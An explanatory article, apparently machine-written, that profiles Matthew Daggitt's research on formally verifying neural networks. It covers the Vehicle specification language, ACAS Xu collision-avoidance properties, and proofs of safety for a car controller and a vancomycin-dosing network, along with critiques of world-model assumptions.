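# Matthew Daggitt on what formal verification can and cannot do for safe machine learning

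## Who Matthew Daggitt is and what it means to verify a neural network

Matthew Daggitt is a computer scientist at the University of Western Australia. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written specification. He currently studies software that contains a neural network, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. With colleagues in Britain, he develops Vehicle, a language for specifying what such a network must do, together with a tool that passes the specification to programs that can prove the network meets it. Most of the networks he uses as examples are small controllers that advise a pilot which way to turn, keep a car on the road or set the dose of a drug.

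### Career and collaborators

Daggitt says on the University of Western Australia's website that he took his doctorate at Cambridge in 2019, on algebraic routing theory, and then worked at Curtin University in Western Australia and Heriot-Watt University in Scotland. He used algebra to prove guarantees about the worst-case behaviour of routing protocols, the rules by which computers choose paths for traffic. He is also chief maintainer of the standard library for Agda, a programming language that can also check proofs. *The Agda standard library* (Daggitt, Allais and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2.0 of the library. He therefore came to neural networks from proof and programming languages, and most of his complaints about the field reflect that training.

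At Heriot-Watt he was a research associate on AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, funded the project, which ran from September 2020 to December 2024 according to the University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* record. Heriot-Watt led it, with Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The investigators wanted lawyers, security experts and engineers to be able to turn policies into properties that a machine can check, and they chose self-driving vehicles and chatbots as applications. They built a tool called Vehicle, according to the University of Southampton's overview of the project.

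Daggitt's main co-authors are Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Wen Kokke of the company Well-Typed, and Robert Atkey of Strathclyde. Komendantskaya founded the laboratory that led AISEC and now works at Southampton and Heriot-Watt. *Vehicle*, the main paper on the tool, credits the underlying analysis to all four, with help from Luca Arnaboldi, and the programming to Daggitt and Kokke, with help from Atkey and Natalia Slusarz. Nearly all the writing is joint, so the closest thing to Daggitt's own voice is a pair of talks, one at the Topos Institute in May 2025 and one at a meeting on formal methods in Australia and New Zealand in June 2026.

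In the later talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) counted 22 contributors to Vehicle from seven universities. He said its users include Schlumberger's research division in Cambridge and Imandra, an American company with a commercial theorem prover, and that the University of Edinburgh teaches advanced verification courses with it. Under "real world uses" he listed a network intrusion detector, a drug-delivery system, a drone controller and "others (unknown)".

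Those figures come from the tool's own developer, and the users he names have ties to his team. Schlumberger and Imandra were both industrial partners of AISEC, Schlumberger sponsored a doctoral student on the team, and Daggitt's slides list Grant Passmore of Imandra among the contributors. The drug-delivery entry corresponds to a published paper that Daggitt did not co-author. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle to verify a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, but the co-authors include Komendantskaya and a Schlumberger researcher. The network was trained on synthetic dosing data and the team presents the case as a benchmark, so it is still some way from clinical use.

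### What a network computes, and what a test of it leaves out

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. The group's tutorial, in Vehicle's *Introduction*, uses the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in the picture. Each link in the network has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it, and each neuron adds up the numbers it receives. In most networks, the neuron then applies a simple rule to the sum, very often replacing it with zero if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and a person learns almost nothing by inspecting one of them.

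A toy case shows what there is to prove. Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons in the middle and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose that $y$ must never be negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1. A tester might find that the output is 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at (1, 0), which both meet the requirement, but a thousand more tests would still leave infinitely many points unchecked. A proof can cover all of them with two cases. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = 2x_2$, which is not negative. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is not negative either. Every point falls into one of these cases, so the requirement holds throughout the range.

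Real networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. Even for small grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about $10^{1888}$ possibilities. Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Daggitt explained the problem to a general audience in a newspaper-style article of April 2021, reprinted by Robohub as *Perfecting self-driving cars*. They wrote that mathematicians know x + y equals y + x without trying every pair of numbers, and that formal verification aims at the same kind of knowledge about software. They added that a car that stops for pedestrians 99% of the time is a success in the laboratory but "a killing machine in the real world".

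A proof needs something definite to prove. That is the specification, a precise statement of what the network must do for every input in a stated range. Most take the form

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where $f$ is the network, $P$ marks out the inputs in question and $Q$ says what the output must be like. In the toy case $P$ is "both inputs lie between 0 and 1" and $Q$ is "$y$ is not negative". An input that satisfies $P$ while its output fails $Q$ is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. Outside $P$ the specification demands nothing. At the inputs 1 and −1 the toy network returns −2, and that breaks no rule. Whoever draws the range too narrowly will therefore get a perfectly valid proof of too little.

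The written statement is necessary even when there is plenty of good data. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input should cause only a small change in the output. This requirement covers inputs that are in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from examples alone and a person has to state it.

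### Neural solvers and interactive theorem provers

Two kinds of software can prove that a network has a property. One, the neural solver, takes a trained network and a specification and searches without human help until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) dates the collective effort to build such solvers to around 2016. Marabou, the first solver Vehicle relied on, treats the network and the opposite of the desired property as one set of constraints and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. If no such numbers exist, the property holds.

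Another solver, alpha-beta-CROWN, starts with a method that needs less computation and pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. In the toy network $h_1$ must lie between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies somewhere between −1 and 2. These bounds prove that $y$ never exceeds 2, but not that it is never negative, because they ignore how $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary together. To settle that, the solver has to split the problem into cases. Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard for every solver.

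In an interactive theorem prover, a person builds the proof and the machine checks each step. Agda is one example, as are Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, which have large libraries of existing mathematics. People use these provers to reason about laws of motion and differential equations, and to prove by induction that a property holds at every future moment. They break a problem into parts, prove results about each part and combine them.

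A neural network can't be broken into meaningful pieces, and it is very big by the standards of a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues report in the *Vehicle* paper that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while neural solvers could handle up to millions. Daggitt says in the 2026 talk that just writing the network down may crash the prover. A solver can establish that a controller's output stays within certain bounds, but it does not model the car that the output steers, or where the car will be a minute later. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that each tool should do the part of the job it is good at, with a shared specification connecting the two parts.

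### The neglected languages

That conclusion depends heavily on the specification. In the 2025 position paper, Daggitt and his co-authors argue that researchers in their own field have put algorithms first and treated the languages for writing specifications as secondary or unimportant. The eleven people who wrote the paper include developers of Marabou and of CAISAR, a French platform that competes with Vehicle.

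Their main example is VNN-LIB, the standard format for giving a problem to a neural network solver. Robustness can be stated in one line of ordinary mathematics, but stating it in VNN-LIB for a set of small digit images takes a couple of thousand lines. The format could refer to only one network at a time. Worse, from a logician's point of view, nobody had formally defined its grammar or its meaning, so nobody could prove that a solver interprets a problem correctly. The networks themselves are stored in a file format called ONNX, whose documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single vague sentence. The people who train networks write the requirement separately, in their own terms, and researchers have found that the version used in training can differ from the version that is verified, even for robustness.

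Cordeiro and colleagues go on to name five things that a good framework would have:

- a specification language with a rigorously defined meaning
- a bridge over the embedding gap, the lack of a practical way to link a property stated in real units to one about the rescaled numbers a network receives
- a bridge over the implementation gap, the difference between the idealised network in the proof and the code that runs
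- certificates, which let an independent program check a solver's answer
- training guided by the specification

No existing tool had all five. They credit Vehicle with at least partial answers on meaning, the embedding gap and training, but they credit alpha-beta-CROWN, one of the best performers in the field's annual competition, with none.

The charge of sloppiness is hard to dispute on this evidence. But language may not be *the* bottleneck, since stating a question more clearly does not make it easier to answer. Daggitt and his co-authors acknowledge in the *Vehicle* paper that the tool cannot verify any kind of specification that Marabou does not already support. It does help people write the right specification and know what they have proved.

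Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), including Daggitt, already address part of the complaint in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They give the format a formal grammar, a type system and a defined meaning, and allow a problem to refer to several networks. They also wrote out the whole standard in Agda to check that it is consistent. ONNX still has no formal meaning, so they list what any network format must supply and define the standard relative to that list.

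The 2025 paper presents a single language for training, specifying and proving as the long-term ideal, but acknowledges that existing tools have too much of a head start for such a language to displace them soon. The nearer goal is one specification language with a compiler that passes each job to a tool that already does it well. Vehicle attempts this. From one specification it generates a loss function, which steers training towards networks that obey the specification; queries, the low-level lists of constraints that a neural solver works on; and a version of the proved property that a person can use inside an interactive theorem prover. The usual alternative is to write the requirement three times and check by eye that the versions agree.

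### What "safety" means in this work

Daggitt and his co-authors use "safety" to mean that a stated property of a component or system holds, such as "the car never leaves the road, provided the wind and the sensor error stay within these limits." Safety in this sense does not cover harms that nobody specified.

The 2021 article had a broader and less precise aim. In it, Daggitt and his two co-authors described research meant to guarantee that self-driving cars obey Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being. No solver can check that law as written, because someone must first decide what counts as injury and which sensor readings and manoeuvres are relevant to it. The article partly acknowledges this, in the closest Daggitt comes to a view on regulation. It notes that rules in the British highway code can conflict, and that working out what a car should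 then do will take lawyers, security experts, system engineers and policymakers as well as programmers.

He co-authored *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), which is about certifying the robustness of networks that process language. But the *Vehicle* paper lists language and vision among the fields where the method does not easily apply, because they lack a clear criterion for a correct answer. Neither of his two talks mentions catastrophic risk from AI.

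## ACAS Xu: why he wants specifications in the terms of the problem

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of its own aircraft (the "ownship") and of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder"), and advises the ownship whether to turn. The five possible advisories are a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn.

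The original design keeps its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft computers. Researchers therefore tried compressing the table into neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 networks that needs less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and produces one score per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

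Katz and colleagues also listed ten properties that the networks should have. Cordeiro and colleagues call ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in neural network verification and credit the properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. ACAS Xu is a good test of Daggitt's position on specifications because it has experts who know what the networks should do.

### Property 3 in two sets of numbers

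Vehicle's tutorial works through the third property on the list. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The network does not receive feet or radians, so the tutorial rescales each measurement with the formula

$$\text{input} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{mean}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

For distance the mean is 19,791.091 and the range is 60,261, so 1500 becomes (1500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.3035. For the ownship's speed the mean is 650 and the range is 1200, so 980 becomes 330 / 1200, or 0.275. The whole condition looks like this:

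| Measurement | Problem space | Input space |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1500 to 1800 ft | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading | 3.10 to 3.1416 rad | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 980 to 1200 ft/s | 0.275 to 0.4583 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

A pilot can read the middle column. The intruder is about a third of a mile away, within 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The right-hand column contains a negative distance. It also reverses the order of the speeds. The ownship's minimum speed is higher than the intruder's (980 against 960), but lower after rescaling (0.275 against 0.3), because the two measurements have different means. A typing error in the right-hand column would be very hard to notice.

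### The argument from the embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues build their case in the *Vehicle* paper on this difference. Write $e$ for the function that rescales the inputs, $f$ for the network and $u$ for the function that turns its outputs back into meaningful quantities. Let $\Phi$ be the property in the problem space and $\Xi$ the corresponding property in the input space. A neural solver can prove $\Xi(f)$. What people care about is $\Phi(u \circ f \circ e)$, the property of the network with its conversions attached, and to get there someone must show that

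$$\forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$$

In words, any network that satisfies the input-space version must also satisfy the problem-space version once the conversions are in place.

Neither kind of prover suits this step. Neural solvers are built for the structure of networks, and they can't handle the arbitrary computation that a conversion function may contain, or discrete problem-space quantities. An interactive theorem prover can handle both, but the user would have to write out $\Xi$ by hand and reason about it. For some networks, $\Xi$ involves tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt says in the May 2025 talk that users do not even want to write this property down, let alone reason about it. He calls the input and output spaces "semantically meaningless" and concludes that software should derive $\Xi$ from $\Phi$ and the conversion functions.

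A single specification in the problem space also replaces three hand-written versions, for training, solving and proving, which someone would otherwise have to compare by eye. Daggitt and his co-authors add that experts who know nothing about machine learning could check such a specification.

ACAS Xu is an easy case of the embedding gap because it has only five inputs and rescaling them takes simple arithmetic. Katz and colleagues listed their properties in feet and radians in 2017 without any special language, and a careful person could convert Property 3 with a calculator in a few minutes. The argument for writing specifications in the terms of the problem is stronger when inputs are larger or conversions involve more than shifting and scaling. But even with ACAS Xu it is possible to make mistakes in the arithmetic, as the tutorial itself shows.

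### From a readable property to a query, and back

Solvers accept queries only about the network's own inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to get rid of the variables that stand for distances and speeds. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain the method with a network that receives the sum and the difference of two numbers, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Its inputs are

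$$x_0 = a_0 + a_1, \qquad x_1 = a_0 - a_1$$

The compiler solves these equations for the original numbers, which gives $a_0$ as half the sum of the two inputs and $a_1$ as half their difference. It then replaces $a_0$ and $a_1$ with these expressions everywhere, so a condition such as $a_0 > 0$ becomes $(x_0 + x_1)/2 > 0$.

For Property 3, the same method rewrites distance as $19{,}791.091 + 60{,}261\,x_0$, and the limits of 1500 and 1800 become the limits on $x_0$ in the table. The solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an input within all five ranges for which "clear of conflict" scores lower than each of the other four advisories. If the solver finds one, Vehicle converts it back to the original units and reports it.

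Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about 0.47 seconds on a laptop processor. Katz and colleagues needed nearly eight hours in 2017 to prove Property 3 on 42 networks, so compiling a readable specification takes negligible time compared with the proof. Specifications for images are harder to compile because solving equations one pixel at a time soon becomes impractical. The compiler therefore substitutes a whole image at once where it can, and in tests with 100 to 6000 inputs, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs.

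Users face two restrictions. The compiler must be able to invert the conversion, so if its equation solver handles only linear equations, the conversion must be linear. A specification also can't alternate "for every" with "there exists", because the solvers themselves can't handle such specifications. The rival languages DNNV and CAISAR are more restrictive because, according to Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, they do not in general allow a specification to include the rescaling step.

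The user has to trust the compiler. The *Vehicle* paper reports proofs in Agda that the translations into queries and into training objectives are sound. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey give an informal argument for the algorithm targeting the newest version of the VNN-LIB format and leave a full formal proof to future work.

### The counterexample on network 1_7

The tutorial uses the solver Marabou to check Property 3 on a network called 1_7, and the property fails. Vehicle prints a counterexample with a distance of 1799.99, an angle of 0.057, a heading of 3.099997, an ownship speed of 980 and an intruder speed of 960.

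Katz and colleagues never required Property 3 of this network. They tested it on all the networks except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, and it held on all 42 they tested. The name 1_7 means that the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and that the aircraft have 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. At the speeds in Property 3, two aircraft 1800 feet apart pass each other in under a second. They will be far apart by the time they reach the same altitude, which is probably why the engineers saw no need for a turn. The tutorial does not mention the exception, so a reader might conclude that the tool has caught a dangerous fault.

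The printed point is not strictly a counterexample either. Property 3 applies only to headings of at least 3.10, and the printed heading, 3.099997, falls just short. Rounding probably caused this. The heading 3.10 corresponds to 0.4933804 in the input space, and if the software cuts that to 0.493380 and converts it back, the result is exactly the printed figure. The other printed values also match six-decimal inputs. The shortfall is less than a thousandth of a degree, which has no practical importance for an aircraft.

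### Readable specifications can still be wrong

The comments in the tutorial's code give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second. Katz and colleagues use feet and feet per second, as does *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The mistake does not affect the proof, since the compiler ignores comments and the numbers match the original paper, but it affects a person who reads the specification to check it. In metres, the encounter starts more than three times as far away, and both aircraft fly at nearly three times the speed of sound.

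This error counts both for and against Daggitt's argument. An aviation expert would probably question a drone speed of 980 metres per second, whereas nobody would question 0.275. But Vehicle did not catch the error, because it treats every measurement as a plain real number. Its type-checker rejects a request for a sixth measurement when there are only five, but it does not distinguish feet from metres. In the tutorial, rescaled and original inputs even have the same underlying type, so the checker would accept one in place of the other.

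The rescaling itself may contain a more serious error. The tutorial takes the ownship's speed to range from 0 to 1200, while Bak and Tran give the range used in training as 100 to 1200. The mean of 650 fits the second range because it is the midpoint. If the network's designers divided by 1100, then 980 should become 0.3, and the tutorial's 0.275 stands for 952.5 feet per second. In that case the solver searched a different range of speeds from the one in the specification, and the counterexample's speed is too low for it to count against Property 3. A compiler would not catch such an error, but writing the conversion into the specification at least gives other people a chance to find it.

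Property 3 also has a gap in its original form. Headings run from −π to π, and at both ends the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction to the ownship. An intruder with a heading of −3.12 is therefore flying almost straight at the ownship, but the property covers only headings from 3.10 upwards, so it leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters. The gap is easy to see once the numbers are treated as angles, which supports the case for readable specifications, though it has been in print since 2017.

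### What Property 3 leaves unproved

Even a correct version of Property 3 would guarantee very little about collisions. At the lowest speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at about 1940 feet per second. Starting 1800 feet apart, they come within 500 feet, the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision, in about 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by roughly 12 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will happen even if the network satisfies Property 3, so safety depends on the advice the network gave much earlier.

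Julian and Kochenderfer, who both co-wrote the Reluplex paper, call properties of this kind "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). A proof that aircraft stay apart has to follow the whole loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, the measurements change and the network gives advice again. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and proved both safe within stated limits on how the aircraft can manoeuvre. Their turning system assumes fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still listed a proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, covering every starting position, as missing.

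Bak and Tran tried to supply one and found near misses instead. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near miss, checking at each step which situations one second earlier could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid so that they had a finite number of cases to run through the networks. If the chain reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they had found a route from a normal start to a near miss. The search found such routes within a minute, and the routes still led to near misses when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

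In one case the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near miss, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same position, directly behind the ownship, but rescaling puts them at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The conversion between problem space and input space can therefore itself create a hazard, and a list of separate properties like Property 3 may not cover it.

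Bak and Tran did prove safety when the ownship flies at 1000 to 1200 feet per second, but only for the version of the system that rounds its measurements. They also showed that random testing is poor at finding near misses. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near misses on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. These networks compress an early prototype, so the result is not evidence that the lookup-table version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

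Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) take another approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They aim to prove safety at every future time without analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together, and they apply their method to networks that give vertical advice. In the May 2025 talk, Daggitt cites their work as a way past a limit of current solvers, which accept only linear specifications even though the laws of motion are mostly nonlinear.

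Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the original lookup table as the specification instead of readable properties, and compare the network with it at every grid point. Wherever the network differs from the table, they store the correct entry in a small second table, which the system checks first. In their best designs for two simplified systems, the network reproduces at least 97% of the entries and the second table corrects the rest. This guarantees much more than ten hand-written properties could, since it determines the advice at every grid point. But no expert can read a specification with millions of entries, and if the original table gives wrong advice, the corrected system will too.

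## A car in a crosswind and a drug-dosing device: from a proved network to a safe system

Proving Property 3 of an ACAS Xu network does not show that two aircraft will stay apart. Daggitt and his co-authors first write down what the whole system must do, then work out what that requires of the network, and only then run a neural solver.

### Two proofs that fit together

A system property is a claim about the whole system, for example "the car never leaves the road". In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe such a system as three layers. A controller $h$ sits at the centre. Ordinary software $S$ passes it sensor readings and acts on its outputs. The world model $W$ surrounds both and is a mathematical description of the system's environment. If $\Psi$ is the system property and $n$ is the trained network with its input and output conversions attached, the goal is to prove $\Psi(W(S(n)))$.

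To get there, they look for a specification $\Phi$ that makes both of these statements true:

$$\forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(W(S(h))) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(n)$$

The left-hand statement means that any controller meeting the specification keeps the system safe. A person proves it in an interactive theorem prover, which doesn't need to load the network because the statement contains no weights. The right-hand statement means that the actual network meets the specification. A neural solver proves it, with Vehicle bridging the embedding gap. Together, the two statements imply the system property.

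The hard part is choosing $\Phi$. It must be strong enough to make the system safe whenever the controller satisfies it, weak enough for some network to satisfy, and in a form the solver accepts. Daggitt and colleagues write in the *Vehicle* paper that finding it usually takes deep expertise in the problem domain, though people who verify conventional software have decades of experience in breaking up proofs like this.

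Because the proof is split, engineers who retrain the network have to repeat only the solver's half. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and Agda and Rocq can use it to reject the combined proof if the file has changed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had already split their safety proofs this way, but according to the 2026 paper, they joined the halves with pen and paper.

### Why automated tools stop after a few hundred steps

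The main automated alternative is reachability analysis. A tool starts with every state the system could begin in, calculates every state it could be in one step later, and repeats. Several such tools, including CORA and JuliaReach, compete each year. The user doesn't have to invent $\Phi$ or write a proof, but the result covers only the steps the tool has calculated. Daggitt and colleagues write that these proofs rarely go beyond a few hundred time steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 300 steps is half a minute. They also write that performance drops quickly as the system becomes more complex.

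That may be enough for a brief encounter between two aircraft, but a car on a long road needs an infinite-horizon guarantee, a proof that the system stays safe at every future time.

Another way to get one is to train a second network as a certificate. This network assigns a number to every state, so that unsafe states lie beyond a threshold the system can never cross. Daggitt and his co-authors object that the main part of the safety argument is then an unverified network. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is more hopeful because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. Ammann directs the programme of that name at ARIA, a British public research funder. The two positions are compatible if someone checks the certificate, and Daggitt and his co-authors suggest that Vehicle could help with that.

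### The car, step by step

In the car example, Daggitt and colleagues adapt a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990, replacing the conventional controller with a three-layer neural network. A car drives along a straight road whose edges are 3 metres either side of the centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and an imperfect sensor measures its position. At each time step the controller receives the current and previous sensor readings, $x$ and $y$, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

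The system property is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Daggitt gives the world model in the 2026 talk as four updates:

- The wind speed changes by the latest shift.
- The new position is the old position plus the velocity plus the new wind speed.
- The new sensor reading is the new position plus the sensor error.
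- The new velocity is the old velocity plus the controller's output.

The wind speed itself has no limit. It could rise by 1 at every step forever, and the controller has no wind gauge. The range of possible wind speeds therefore keeps growing, so a calculation that lists reachable states step by step never finishes.

The specification for the controller is

$$|x| \leq 3.25 \ \text{ and } \ |y| \leq 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ |\,\text{controller}(x, y) + 2x - y\,| < 1.25$$

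The expression $2x - y$ comes from the laws of motion in the model. Let $p$ be the car's current position and $q$ its previous one. In the last step the car moved by $p - q$, which equals its old velocity plus the current wind speed. In the next step it will move by the same amount again, plus the controller's correction, plus the next shift in the wind, $\delta$:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p + (p - q) + \text{controller}(x, y) + \delta$$

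The wind speed and the velocity have both dropped out, which is why the controller can manage without measuring either. It doesn't know the true positions, however, only the readings. If the sensor errors are $\varepsilon$ now and $\varepsilon'$ one step ago, then $p = x - \varepsilon$ and $q = y - \varepsilon'$. Substituting these gives

$$p_{\text{next}} = \big[\text{controller}(x, y) + 2x - y\big] - 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \delta$$

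The specification keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size. The current sensor error counts twice, so it adds at most 0.5, while the previous error adds at most 0.25 and the wind shift at most 1. The total is below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3, so the next position is on the road.

Induction extends this to all future time. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, both readings are within 3.25, so the specification applies and the car is on the road at the third step. The same reasoning applied to the second and third steps shows that the car is on the road at the fourth, and so on. The base case assumes that the car begins on the centre line in still air with no sideways velocity. After one step it can be at most 1 metre off centre.

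Vehicle produces two queries for the network's half of the proof. The solver searches for readings that make the bracket 1.25 or more in the first query, and −1.25 or less in the second. Daggitt and colleagues have completed the system proof in the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

The derivation also shows that the network's task is simple. The formula $y - 2x$ satisfies the specification perfectly, since it makes the bracket zero, and it would keep the car within 1.75 metres of the centre. A programmer could write that controller in one line, but the example uses a network to show how the two proofs connect.

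The numbers leave no margin either. If the wind could shift by 1.1, the same sum would come to 3.1 and the proof would fail, though the car might well stay on the road anyway.

The world model also leaves out a lot. The car has no width, so it counts as on the road when its centre is exactly at the edge. The model records its position only at each time step, and Daggitt and his co-authors acknowledge that a continuous model would be better. The car can also change velocity instantly by any amount. If the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one was −3.25, the specification requires the car's sideways velocity to change by between 8.5 and 11 metres per time step, and the model allows this.

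### The vancomycin device

The second case uses continuous time. The device gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the system property is that the drug's concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, $C_{\text{safe}}$. The network takes the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

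Daggitt and colleagues use a standard model from pharmacology that treats the body as a single compartment of blood. A dose $D$ produces this concentration after time $t$:

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here $V_d$ is the volume of blood, and $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration from each dose rises, peaks at time $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all the doses so far.

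The specification for the network is that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the limit:

$$c + C(\text{dose}, t^*) \leq C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to } C_{\text{safe}}$$

For example, if the limit were 40 units and the patient's concentration were 15, the network could give any dose that adds at most 25 units at its peak.

This condition is enough only under the assumption that the device gives doses at regular intervals at least as long as the time to peak. Every earlier dose has then peaked by the time a new one arrives, so the drug left from earlier doses can only decline from its current level. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total never exceeds the current level plus that peak, a sum the specification keeps within the limit. Induction on the number of doses extends this result to any length of treatment.

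The team needed both kinds of prover because of the mathematics involved. The peak time contains a logarithm and may be irrational, so Vehicle can't pass it to the solver exactly. Instead, Vehicle uses upper and lower bounds on the two exponentials, which the user proves correct in Rocq. Agda would have been a poor choice because its standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, let alone a theory of differential equations. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and relies on existing libraries for derivatives, continuity and numerical bounds.

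The network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, with about 9,000 parameters in total. The team trained it with a loss function generated from the specification, then used Marabou to prove that it meets the specification. They believe theirs is the first infinite-horizon safety proof in a general-purpose theorem prover for a continuous system with a neural controller.

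The paper's heading for its main safety theorem is too broad. According to the heading, the concentration never reaches a critical value, whatever neural network is used. This is false, because a network could output an enormous dose. The theorem the team proves includes the missing condition that the network meets the specification.

Several other conditions limit what the theorem covers:

- **Fixed rates.** Absorption and elimination stay the same throughout treatment, so the proof does not apply to a patient whose body starts to clear the drug more slowly.
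- **One set of rates per check.** The Rocq proof holds for any positive $k_a$ and $k_e$ that differ from each other, but the solver checks the network for particular values that the user supplies. A patient with different values needs a new check.
- **A restricted group of patients.** The specification covers ages from 18 to 89, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and weights up to 100. It requires nothing of the network for a patient with a fever of 40.5.

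As in *Vancomycert*, the training data were simulated. This doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the solver checks the finished network however it was trained. It does affect whether the doses would cure patients. The safety property doesn't require the doses to work, since a device that never gives any drug also satisfies the specification.

### Is the world model right?

Both proofs are about mathematical models of a car and a patient. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes this reliance on models the main objection to a much more ambitious research programme. Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and that the hard part is modelling the world accurately enough. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to show that internal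 bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical behaviour will at best concern "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time".

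Dickson's targets include Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The structure closely resembles Daggitt's, but they want to apply it to systems far more capable than a steering controller. They reply to the objection in advance by arguing that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit".

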